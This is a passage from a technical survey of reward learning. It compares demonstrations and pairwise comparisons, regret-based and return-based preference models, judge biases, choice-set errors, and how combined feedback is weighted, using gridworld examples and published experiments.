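In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is simply doing the task is equally likely to use either surface, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely and then sees a person on the pavement. If it assumes the person is simply doing the task, it concludes with probability 2/3 that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden.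 Mistaking a teacher for someone simply doing the task therefore makes the robot's conclusion too weak, while the opposite mistake can make it certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ be an ordinary demonstrator and H₁ a teacher, and let R₀ and R₁ be the learners that assume each of them. If U is the payoff that the person and the learner share, such as the accuracy of the inference, then

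U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer inequalities hold because each learner responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because teaching, by definition, works at least as well on R₀ as ordinary behaviour does.

They then used demonstrations from 60 participants in small gridworlds. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others also earned whatever a later learner scored after seeing their demonstration. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and walk over safe tiles repeatedly. As the theory predicts, R₁ did worse with ordinary demonstrators than R₀ did with teachers. But even with participants who were trying to teach, R₁ was slightly less accurate than R₀, though the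 difference was not statistically significant.

One reason is that only 70 per cent of these participants fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. In simulations, this mixture reduced R₁'s accuracy to 90 per cent, but R₁ was still more accurate than R₀. People must therefore also have departed from the teaching model in other ways.

Giving R₁ a mixed model that predicted the participants' behaviour much better didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan prove that one human model can predict behaviour better than another but infer rewards worse. In their example, one model makes nine observed actions four times as probable as another model does, but gives the true rewards a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148. (The paper misprints an exponent in the expression for 0.148.) The better predictions are of an action that occurs under only one of the two rewards,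 so observing it identifies the reward whichever model is used. Hong and colleagues' upper bound on reward error shrinks as predictions improve, but the actual error can grow while staying within the bound.

A person can teach less through a comparison than through a demonstration, because they can only pick one of two clips. But someone with no preference between a clip of walking on grass and one of walking on pavement can still pick the grass to show that it is allowed. The probabilities are then the same as in the demonstration.

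### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

If a judge ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, the learner does not have to assume that any of them is good. Brown and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* with an algorithm called T-REX, which fits a reward function that gives higher-ranked trajectories higher total rewards. They tested it on simulated robots, using demonstrations of deliberately limited quality. For two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the learned policies performed significantly better than the demonstrations at every quality level. This is evidence that a learner can infer what demonstrators were trying to do even when they did it badly.

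For example, suppose three clumsy runs cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, and a judge ranks longer runs higher. A learner that treats all three as nearly optimal may infer that the aim is to run about 2 metres. If the learner uses the ranking instead, it can infer that further is better, and its agent may run 10 metres. But the ranking contains no evidence about distances beyond 3 metres, so the agent relies on the assumed form of the reward function there.

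T-REX trains on random excerpts of trajectories and ranks them in the same order as the full trajectories. This can introduce wrong labels even when the judge makes no mistakes. On the grid, the full detour ranks above the full puddle path. If we cut both after two moves, the detour excerpt ends at E and the puddle excerpt reaches the goal, but T-REX still ranks the detour excerpt higher. Excerpts from later in the detour include the goal, which partly corrects this.

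*TROFI* (2025) later extended the method to offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It infers a reward in the same way and needs a ranking of only some of the recorded trajectories.

### Judges have biases too

Learning rewards from rankings replaces an assumption about how the demonstrator acts with one about how the judge ranks. Judging avoids some of the errors demonstrators make, such as neglecting what happens beyond the clip, but people who misperceive rewards do so whether they are acting or judging.

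Chan and colleagues model the bias from prospect theory by replacing a gain of r with log(1 + r) and a loss of r with −c log(1 + r). If c = 2, the human values the goal on the grid at 2.4 instead of 10, and the puddle at −2.8 instead of −3. A learner whose model omits this bias but is otherwise correct infers these distorted values from both demonstrations and comparisons. If something then blocks the dry route, the learner's agent prefers wandering forever, which returns 0, to crossing the puddle to the goal, which returns −0.6 under the inferred rewards but 6 under the true ones.

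Caring only about the best moment may be even more natural in a judge than in a demonstrator. Suppose such a judge, with β = 1, sees clips of three moves, with rewards of (4, 4, 4), (5, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0). The judge prefers the second clip to each of the others 73 per cent of the time and has no preference between the first and the third. A learner that assumes partial return without discounting, and is told which moves are worth 0, can fit these answers exactly. It infers a reward of 1 for the move worth 5 and a reward of 0 for the move worth 4, because repeating the move worth 4 does not make the judge like the clip more.

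It would help if the learner could infer the bias from the same data as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) examined this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a learner that infers both from a single stream of data by choosing the simplest joint explanation will always find degenerate solutions.

People with different rewards can make the same choices if they also differ in how they choose. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and whose rewards for two actions are 1 and 0, takes the first action 73 per cent of the time. So does a person with β = −1 and rewards of −1 and 0, who tends to choose the action they like less. So does a person who values both actions equally but has a habit of taking the first one that often.

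The same argument applies to judgements. In the logistic formula for comparisons, changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves every answer's probability the same, for segments of any length. The learner therefore cannot use more answers to distinguish a sensible judge from a perverse one with the opposite reward. A preference for simple explanations hardly helps, because the two descriptions differ by only two minus signs. To rule out the perverse judge, the learner needs an assumption that doesn't come from the data, such as that people usually prefer what is better by their own standards. This assumption is easy to accept, but it is not enough to answer subtler questions, such as whether a person exaggerates losses or really dislikes puddles that much.

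Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues concluded this approach faces significant practical challenges. Chan and colleagues report that it had very little advantage over assuming Boltzmann behaviour, and that Shah and colleagues attributed this to their deep-learning model being more brittle than exact planning.

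A researcher can avoid the impossibility result by first estimating a person's biases on a task where the researcher knows the person's reward, as in the calibration rounds of Ghosal and colleagues, and then inferring the unknown reward in a separate step. This would also work for judges, who could compare clips according to an assigned reward, although their biases may again differ when they pursue their own goals.

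### Options the person never considered

Even an unbiased choice is misleading if the learner is wrong about the alternatives. Suppose a shop sells a cheap packet of peanuts and an expensive one with flashy packaging, and a shopper notices only the expensive one and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce errors about the choice set, the set of options a person chooses from.

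They classify these errors by whether the person could have chosen the best option and by how the learner's assumed set differs from the real one. To measure the harm, they simulated people who always picked their best available route through one of four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava. The learner used a Boltzmann model to infer how the person valued lava and each additional step. Regret is the return lost compared with a learner that knew the real options, so a negative value means that the error happened to help:

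| Class | Options the learner assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Some extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Some extra options | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most errors didn't change the learner's behaviour enough to matter. With 24 trials per class, the differences among the A classes are well within the noise. The high average for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret, the highest being 24.7.

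The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images because, as Freedman and colleagues prove, swapping the real set of options with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret if the person would choose the same option from either set. The average regret is therefore 0 when both arrangements are equally likely, which is little help to a designer whose errors all go in one direction.

In one B3 case, the learner inferred the opposite of the true reward. The person had only long routes that crossed a lot of lava, and chose the one with slightly less. The learner's set included this route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route the person had rejected. Because the chosen route was the worst in the learner's set, the learner inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes.

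For a simpler example, suppose the walker in the grid never notices the way down from S and walks through the puddle every time. A Boltzmann learner that assumes they considered the detour lowers its estimate of the puddle penalty after every walk, and eventually infers that the puddle is rewarding. Asking the walker to compare the complete paths corrects the error, because it shows them the detour.

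Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias. They simulated a person who assumed that a route must end at the goal, because "goal" can mean the end of a task. This person never considered avoiding the lava by staying away from the goal, so they demonstrated a long route through the lava. The learner treated the safer route as one the person had considered and rejected, and the learner's regret was 0.67.

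Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. I find this advice too optimistic, because assuming too many options also makes B2 more likely. The walker who never notices the detour is an example of B2. Freedman and colleagues argue that B2 cannot lead to the worst kind of inference, but they assume the person has at least two options.

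In a comparison, the two options shown are known, but the learner can still infer the wrong reward if the person pays attention to only one of them. If they watch one clip at random and pick it, their answers are random, with the effects described earlier. If they always watch and pick the more striking clip, the learner infers that they like whatever makes clips striking, as it did with the peanuts. A designer can check whether people watched both clips, but can't check in the same way which routes a demonstrator considered.

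### Options that are almost the same

A complete list of options can also mislead a Boltzmann learner if some of them are nearly identical. Freedman and colleagues mention a model from *Less is more* (Bobu et al., 2020) that allows for people's indifference between similar options.

Suppose a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right and has no preference. The learner's list of possible routes contains one on the left and nine on the right that differ only by slight wobbles. If all ten have the same reward, a Boltzmann model over trajectories gives them equal probability, so it predicts that the person will go right 90 per cent of the time. The person goes right only half the time, and the learner can fit this only by assigning a higher reward to the left. With β = 1, it infers a difference of log 9, or about 2.2, which is entirely due to how many versions of each route are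 on the list.

Modelling the person's choices one step at a time with optimal Q-values avoids this problem if the person has only two actions at the obstacle. The problem returns if the designer divides the actions unevenly, for example by allowing one way to steer left and nine ways to steer right. The maximum-entropy model has a related problem, because extra choices later on a route raise its soft Q-value even if they make no difference to the person.

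The learner could treat near-copies as one option and divide that option's probability among them. It would then predict that the person goes right half the time and would infer no preference. But this requires knowing which differences matter to the person. Two routes that look almost the same on a map may be very different to someone who wants to keep away from a neighbour's flower bed.

A comparison between one route on the left and one on the right avoids the problem, because the other eight routes are not options. An indifferent person picks each side half the time, and the learner correctly infers equal rewards. If a researcher asks for the best of all ten clips, the person may again pick a side first and then one of its routes, and a Boltzmann learner will make the same error as it does with demonstrations.

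## Comparisons judged by regret but read as return

Most learners that use comparisons assume that people add up the rewards in each clip. People may instead judge how good the decisions in the clip are. A learner that misses this difference misreads their answers, yet the reward it infers can still rank all policies correctly. The opposite mistake, assuming that people judge decisions when they really add up rewards, tends to do more damage. (Algebra and worked figures without a named source are again derivations.)

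### The regret model

Regret compares the best return available at the start of a clip with the best return still possible after the moves it shows. Let V*(s) be the value of the best action in state s, and G(σ) the partial return. For a segment of n moves in a deterministic environment, Knox and colleagues define

regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − [G(σ) + γⁿ V*(sₙ)]

The regret model is the usual logistic formula with negated regret in the place of partial return:

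P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)]))

On the six-cell grid, suppose one clip shows the walk S, D, E and another shows the same walk backwards, E, D, S. No move in either clip earns a reward, so both clips have a partial return of 0, and a person who judges by return has no preference. But the forward walk is optimal, with a regret of 7.29 − 0.81 × 9 = 0, while the backward walk leads away from the goal and has a regret of 9 − 0.81 × 7.29 = 3.10. With β = 1, a person who judges by regret prefers the forward walk 96 per cent of the time.

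In a stochastic environment, this formula would credit or blame decisions for luck. Knox and colleagues therefore use a more general one, which gives the same result whenever every move has a certain outcome:

regret(σ) = Σ_t γᵗ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ_t γᵗ A*(s_t, a_t)

Suppose a judge knows that the ice on the pond holds half the time, so crossing is worth −0.5 and staying on the bank is worth 0. Crossing then has a regret of 0.5, whether the clip ends in a safe arrival or a fall. With β = 1, the judge prefers staying on the bank in 62 per cent of comparisons with either kind of crossing.

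A judge who applied the deterministic formula to the same clips would prefer a safe crossing to staying on the bank 88 per cent of the time, because the crossing turned out well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats this way of judging as a separate model, called change in expected return. It resembles the bootstrapped return described earlier, but subtracts the value of the starting state.

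### What answers based on regret reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons judged by regret identify the optimal policies. They assume unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments of some fixed length, and a person who picks the segment with lower regret more than half the time. A segment has a regret of 0 if all its actions are optimal and a positive regret otherwise, so the person's answers rank the optimal segments highest. A reward function that reproduces all the answers ranks the same segments highest, so it makes the same actions optimal in every state.

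The proof works with or without noise. It even works if the learner has to infer the discount rate, as long as the agent then uses the inferred rate.

Error-free answers based on partial return can't always do this because, as shown earlier, they don't indicate which gambles are worth taking, while answers based on regret do. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses between a safe outcome worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. A person who judges by regret prefers both outcomes of the gamble to the safe outcome if the win is 11, but prefers the safe outcome to both if the win is 9.

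The theorem guarantees only the right optimal policies, but we can derive a stronger result if the noise is logistic with a known β. Comparisons of single moves give the difference between any two optimal advantages. Since the best action in every state has an advantage of 0, the learner can work out every other advantage from these differences. Two rewards with the same optimal advantages differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, so the learner recovers the whole policy ordering.

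Comparisons judged by regret reveal exactly as much about the reward as Boltzmann demonstrations with a known β. They therefore lack the extra information about individual transitions that comparisons based on return contain.

### How people judged clips in an experiment

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. They designed the game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, nearly all three moves long. The researchers removed anyone who failed a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 of the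 original 143 people.

They gave each model the true rewards, fitted only a scale, and measured how well it predicted answers that it had not seen:

| Model of the answers | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights for start value, return and end value | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, but neither model predicted very well. Regret's log loss of 0.573 is roughly equivalent to giving each actual answer a probability of 56 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary pairs. Allowing for a constant share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not improve any of the models.

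In the best-fitting model, scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the value of a clip's final state has a weight of 0.94 and the value of its starting state has a weight of −0.53. Pure regret would give weights of 1 and −1, and pure return would give 0 for both. People therefore counted the value of the final state almost fully, but counted the value of the starting state only about half as much as pure regret would.

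The rewards learned with the regret model were also better. This model is harder to fit because the learner needs V* for every reward function it considers, which normally means solving a planning problem each time. Knox and colleagues avoided this by choosing a set of policies in advance and computing how often each one would collect each kind of reward. The learner could then estimate V* for any candidate reward from the policy in the set that performed best under that reward.

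With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced a nearly optimal policy in the delivery game, though the regret model's policy was usually slightly better. With fewer answers, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often. The partial return model needed clips in which the game ended early, because comparisons of equal-length clips cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Without such clips, the partial return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

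Knox and colleagues also simulated people who followed each model exactly, and gave the learner the correct model. With 30 comparisons, the learner behaved near-optimally in 83 of 100 random gridworlds under the regret model and 73 under the return model. With 3,000, the figures were 96 and 91.

### Regret read as return

If people do judge by regret, most existing systems have interpreted their answers wrongly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, work out what such systems learn. Both models have the form

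P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( Σ_t g(move t of σ₁) − Σ_t g(move t of σ₂) )

leaving out discounting and β. For a person who judges by return, g is the reward. For a person who judges by regret, g is the optimal advantage. The learner fits g to the answers and calls it the reward in both cases, so from people who judge by regret it learns an approximation of A*.

If the approximation is exact, the same policies are optimal under the learned reward and the true reward. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0, and an agent achieves 0 by always taking the best action. The result holds at any discount rate, because an agent that can collect 0 at every step gains nothing by accepting a loss now.

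A stronger result follows from the theory of equivalent rewards (a derivation). By definition,

A*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')] − V*(s)

This is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V* and then an S'-redistribution that replaces each reward with its average over next states. The learned reward therefore ranks all policies correctly at the person's discount rate, and its STARC distance from the true reward is 0. In terms of the four conditions for robustness, the person answers exactly as the return model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward.

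On the grid, the learned reward is 0 for every move of the detour, including the last one into the goal, and −1.29 for stepping into the puddle from S. The detour returns 0, the puddle path −1.29, and wandering on dry cells forever −7.29. Each true return is exactly 7.29 higher. Someone inspecting the learned rewards would see no sign that the goal matters, but an agent that maximises the learned return still reaches the goal by the best route.

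The learned reward can also speed up training, because it immediately penalises each bad move. In 100 gridworlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the exact advantage than when trained on the true reward. When trained on an approximate advantage learned from 100,000 comparisons, it needed an amount between the two.

The result assumes that people subtract the full value of the starting state, but the weights from the delivery game suggest they subtract only about half. Subtracting half is not enough to prevent the failure described earlier, in which a bonus for arriving in promising states keeps the agent walking back and forth. If a person on the grid judges single moves with the weights 1, 0.94 and −0.53, walking between E and F forever returns 30.6 under the learned reward, while finishing the detour returns only 12.4. The bonus counts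 for less in longer clips, because it appears once per clip instead of once per move, and it cancels when the compared clips have the same start. Learning from the real answers in the delivery game did not go this badly, at least with the clips that ended early.

### Errors in the learned advantage

With limited data, the learner gets some advantages wrong, and the highest advantage in a state may no longer be 0. An agent could ignore this by taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. The usual agent instead treats the advantages as rewards and adds them up over time, so small errors can accumulate.

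The most harmful error is in the constant that comparisons between equal-length clips leave undetermined. As shown earlier, adding a constant to every reward on the grid can make the agent wander forever or take the puddle path. Adding a constant to advantages that are used as rewards can do the same. An agent that instead picks the action with the highest advantage is unaffected.

If every advantage is within ε of its true value, both ways of using the advantages lower the true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) (a derivation). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of 0.1 lowers it by at most 2. Without discounting, there is no such limit. On an undiscounted grid, moving between D and E delays reaching the goal without lowering the return, so these moves have an advantage of 0. An error of +0.01 in each is enough to keep the agent there forever.

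Knox and colleagues looked for this problem in loops, segments that start and end in the same state. In an undiscounted task, a loop with a positive total keeps the agent from ever finishing. If all loops have negative totals, the agent finishes as soon as it profitably can. This bias toward continuing or finishing helps when it agrees with the optimal behavior and hurts otherwise. They trained learners 1,080 times on 90 small gridworlds. Adding up the advantages performed differently from picking the highest one in only 75 of these runs, and in 73 of those the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

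The learner can reduce the bias if some clips continue past the end of the task, where every further step has a reward of 0. In 30 gridworlds, such clips brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

Another remedy is to subtract the highest advantage in each state from all the advantages there. Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it can do harm if people actually judge by return. On the grid, applying it to the true rewards would cancel the goal's 10 points, and walking between D and E forever would then be as good as the detour.

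### What is lost when the environment changes

An advantage combines what the person wants with how the environment works. The earlier judge knew the ice held half the time and so rated crossing the pond 0.5 worse than staying on the bank. If the ice later thickens and holds 90 per cent of the time, crossing is worth 1.5, but the learned reward for crossing is still −0.5, so the agent stays on the bank. Answers based on return would have revealed the value of each outcome, as shown earlier, and the learner could have calculated the new value of crossing from those.

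Even in a deterministic environment, whether the learned reward still works after a change depends on the type of change. Suppose a fence on the grid closes the way from E to F, so the goal is reachable only through the puddle. If the agent can no longer choose to go right from E, the learned reward still works. The puddle path returns −1.29 and wandering returns −7.29, so the agent crosses the puddle, now its best option. An agent that just picks the highest advantage fails here, because at E it prefers going back to D (−1.71) to entering the puddle (−3), and from D it returns to E. But if the agent can still choose to go right from E and just bumps into the fence, the learned reward for that move is still 0, and an agent that adds up rewards pushes against the fence forever.

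Restricting the reward class causes further errors, because a simple true reward can have complicated advantages. Suppose the learner assumes that only entering the goal and entering the puddle carry rewards. A person who judges by regret compares the two possible moves at F, and the moves up and right at E. From these comparisons, the learner infers a reward of 1.9 for the goal and −3 for the puddle. If the fence then leaves only the puddle path, crossing returns −1.29 under these rewards and wandering returns 0. The agent therefore never goes to the goal, although the true return from crossing is 6.

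Knox and colleagues' first paper has some evidence on such transfer. They tested the rewards learned from real people in the delivery game on 100 other maps with the same underlying rewards. The regret model did as well as the return model for some amounts of data and better for others. In the clearest cases, the return model failed to reach near-optimal behaviour about twice as often as the regret model.

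### Return read as regret

The opposite error occurs when people add up rewards and the learner assumes they judge by regret. Any set of optimal advantages can serve as a reward function, so a return learner can fit answers based on regret exactly. A regret learner usually can't fit answers based on return, because it needs the best move in every state to have the same value of 0, and most reward functions don't have this property. (Rewards that do have it are equal to their own optimal advantages, so the two models agree about them.)

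On the grid, suppose the learner knows the goal's reward and must infer the puddle's reward from the two-move clips that start at S. A person who judges by return values the puddle clip at 6 and the detour clip at 0, so they almost always prefer the puddle clip. The regret learner treats this preference as evidence that entering the puddle is a good decision. But the puddle clip's regret can be at most 2.11 lower than the detour clip's, because if the puddle's reward were very high, leaving it for the goal would be a mistake. The best fit gives the puddle a reward of +2.11 instead of its true −3, so the agent walks through it.

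When the person judges by regret but the learner assumes return, the learner infers a puddle penalty of 10.29 from the same two clips, the same value as with bootstrapped return. This penalty is also wrong, but the agent still takes the detour.

More varied questions would expose the error. For example, someone who judges by return nearly always prefers moving from F to the goal over moving from D to E. Both moves are optimal, so under the true rewards the regret model predicts no preference.

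Knox and colleagues simulated both errors in 100 gridworlds. Each model did best on answers it had generated, and reading regret as return did better than reading return as regret. They don't find this worrying, since people don't seem to judge by return. Still, it's a reason to assume return if nobody has checked how the people in question judge.

### The discount rate and the environment matter again

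Comparisons judged by regret depend on everything that might happen after the clip, because V* and Q* do. Even a comparison of two single moves therefore depends on how patient the person is and what they believe about the environment. If the person judged by return instead, the discount rate would matter only within the clip, and where actions lead wouldn't matter at all.

For example, the walker who overestimates the strength of the ice prefers a clip of a crossing to a clip of staying on the bank in 82 per cent of comparisons, even when the crossing ends in a fall. They cross at the same rate in demonstrations, so the learner's agent makes the same mistake whether it learns from comparisons or demonstrations.

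The regret model depends on the reward only through optimal advantages, so potential shaping and S'-redistribution leave its predictions unchanged. Skalse and Abate's two theorems on demonstrations require this invariance, and they therefore extend to the regret model (a derivation). If any reward function is possible, the regret model cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 when there is an error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities, however small.

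This is compatible with Knox and colleagues' proof that the discount need not be known. The proof is about policies that are optimal under the inferred reward and the inferred discount together, and the errors in the two can cancel.

### Why demonstrations don't have this ambiguity

A Boltzmann demonstrator chooses among actions in a single state, so V*(s) is the same for all of them. Replacing Q* with A* in the Boltzmann formula therefore leaves every probability unchanged, so seeking a high return and avoiding regret produce the same behavior. The two segments in a comparison, however, can start and end in different states, and then the person's answer depends on whether they take the values of those states into account. In a deterministic environment, the distinction also makes no difference when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

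The closest equivalent in a demonstration is a person who chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This is the same as a discount rate of 0, so it is an extreme case of the error about discounting.

### Language models and learning without a reward

The regret model also changes how we might interpret chatbot training. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, which include ChatGPT and Llama 2, annotators compare single replies. Developers fit a reward to their choices and then train the model to maximise the reward of each reply separately, as if the discount factor were 0. If annotators judge by return, this makes little sense in a long conversation, where, for example, a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but make the next reply much better.

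If annotators judge by regret, they already take the rest of the conversation into account when they compare replies. The learned function is then an advantage, and choosing the reply with the highest score is correct at any discount rate. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations, so its success is not evidence for either, and this argument does not show how annotators judge replies. The distinction matters for future systems that add up a learned reward over several turns, because their designers would have to decide whether that reward is an advantage.

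A learner that assumes the regret model can also do without a reward function. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Hejna and colleagues (2023) derived contrastive preference learning from this model. The method learns a policy directly from comparisons, so it doesn't have to recompute optimal values each time the estimated reward changes.

The earlier formula for maximum-entropy behaviour shows why this is possible. With an entropy weight of α, it becomes

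α log π(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage for a maximum-entropy agent. The learner can therefore replace the advantages in the regret model with α log π and choose the policy that makes the answers most probable. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which fixes the undetermined constant.

But a policy can't be re-optimised when the environment changes. The method also depends on people judging by regret. Suppose they judge by return instead, and compare single moves from a state where one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 0 but leads to a larger reward later. With α = 1 and β = 1, the learned policy takes the immediate reward 73 per cent of the time, however large the later reward is.

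### Getting people to follow the assumed model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the model instead of changing the model to suit people. They tested three methods, again using the delivery game. One group saw each clip's regret or partial return on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised with feedback. For the rest, only the question changed. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", the version for return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the version for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

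The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the target model, compared with a control group, and whether a learner that assumed this model then learned a better reward:

| Method | Target | People (changed / control) | Answers closer to target | Better reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
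| Training | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Question | Return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Question, game with random jumps | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
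| Question, game with random jumps | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

Displaying the numbers works, but it is only possible if the designer already knows the reward. Training is more practical and had a clear effect within the same game. When people moved to a new game with different rewards, those trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for those trained in return) and less confidence in their calculations. Changing the question is the easiest method but had the smallest effect. In the game with random jumps, a question meant to get people to judge by change in expected return moved them significantly towards regret instead.

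In the experiment with a new game, the control group had seen only a running score, which is partial return. The regret model still fitted their answers better than the return model fitted the answers of people trained on return.

The significance levels warrant caution because the tests compare individual answers. With about fifty answers from each of nine or ten people, a few unusual people could strongly influence the results. In the training experiment, the comprehension checks also removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training.

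A more basic objection is that these methods change what the answers measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change only how people express their reward function, not the function itself. Their reply is reasonable for the experiment, because everyone had learned the same rewards and the researchers could check the result against them, but nobody can make that check outside the laboratory.

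People trained to judge by return agreed only moderately with the rule they had learned (4.2 out of 7), compared with 6.3 for those trained to judge by regret. Many of the return group's answers therefore followed a rule they had doubts about. But every way of asking influences the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that annotators change their answers when they think they are training a system. The researchers regard preference data as closer to a survey than to a direct observation of what people want.

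Asking people about immediate outcomes is legitimate if they understand the question and the learner interprets their answers accordingly. Their answers also give the learner the information about individual outcomes that demonstrations lack. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking about both return and regret, since answers about return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and answers about regret show whether buying a ticket was wise.

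In the pond example, combining questions about outcomes with questions about decisions also reveals what the person believes. Answers about outcomes show that the person values a safe crossing at 2 and a fall at −3. If answers about decisions show that they value the choice to cross at 1.5, they must believe that the ice holds 90 per cent of the time. A designer who knows that it holds only half the time can then correct for the mistake.

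## Combining the two data sources when one model is wrong

Demonstrations and comparisons are vulnerable to different errors, so a learner might use both and hope that each corrects the other. Whether this works depends on how much weight each source gets. (Algebra and worked figures without a named source are again derivations.)

### One likelihood for both sources

Suppose the same reward function R produces a person's demonstrations and comparisons, and the two kinds of data are independent once R is fixed. The probability of all the data is then a product:

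P(data | R) = Π_i P(demonstration i | R, β_D) · Π_j P(answer j | R, β_C)

β_D and β_C are the noise levels that the learner assumes for demonstrations and comparisons. The best-fitting reward makes the product as large as possible.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives this product by treating feedback as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options. A grounding function maps each option to a robot trajectory or a distribution over trajectories, which lets the model cover other kinds of feedback. For example, switching a robot off maps to the trajectory in which it stays where it is, and doing nothing maps to the one it would otherwise have followed. The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each option, so any mixture of feedback fits into the same product, with a separate β for each type. Ghosal and colleagues add that nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance in a stochastic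 environment, so they model demonstrations one action at a time.

The paper justifies the Boltzmann formula by considering a person who accepts an expected reward that falls short of the best by ε. The most random way of choosing with that average shortfall is a Boltzmann choice, and a smaller ε means a higher β. This makes β depend on the options as well as the person. For someone who accepts a shortfall of 0.5, β is 0.55 when they compare two clips that differ by 2, and 1.65 when they choose among ten routes, nine of which are worth 2 less than the best. Modeling a person who is equally careful in both tasks can therefore require two values of β.

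Different kinds of feedback are not independent when people choose which kind to give. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path, the available corrections were probably bad. The paper models the choice of feedback type as another Boltzmann choice. In a simulated grid with lava, a learner that took this choice into account inferred the reward better. But when the simulated people picked the type at random, treating their choice as Boltzmann led to high regret. According to the paper, it is therefore safer to ignore the choice of type when people make it poorly.

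### How β becomes a weight

A wrong β usually changes only the size of the reward inferred from one source, but when two sources are combined, this remains true only if the errors in both β values change the size by the same factor.

Suppose a muddy cell costs a walker 2 and an extra step costs 1. The demonstrations contain only choices between muddy and dry routes of equal length, and the comparisons contain only dry routes of different lengths. The walker's β is 1 in both, but the learner assumes β_D = 4 and β_C = 1. It infers a cost of 0.5 for mud and 1 for a step, and these values fit all the data exactly. Its agent then crosses a muddy cell to save a step, although the walker would prefer the extra step.

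If both sources contain choices about the same feature, the learner has to compromise. Let θ_D and θ_C be the values it would infer from each source alone, and let n_D and n_C be the numbers of choices, each between having one more unit of the feature and not having it. When the reward gaps are small compared with the noise, the joint estimate is roughly a weighted average:

θ̂ ≈ (n_D β_D² θ_D + n_C β_C² θ_C) / (n_D β_D² + n_C β_C²)

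Doubling β_D halves θ_D, as before, but it also quadruples the weight of the demonstrations.

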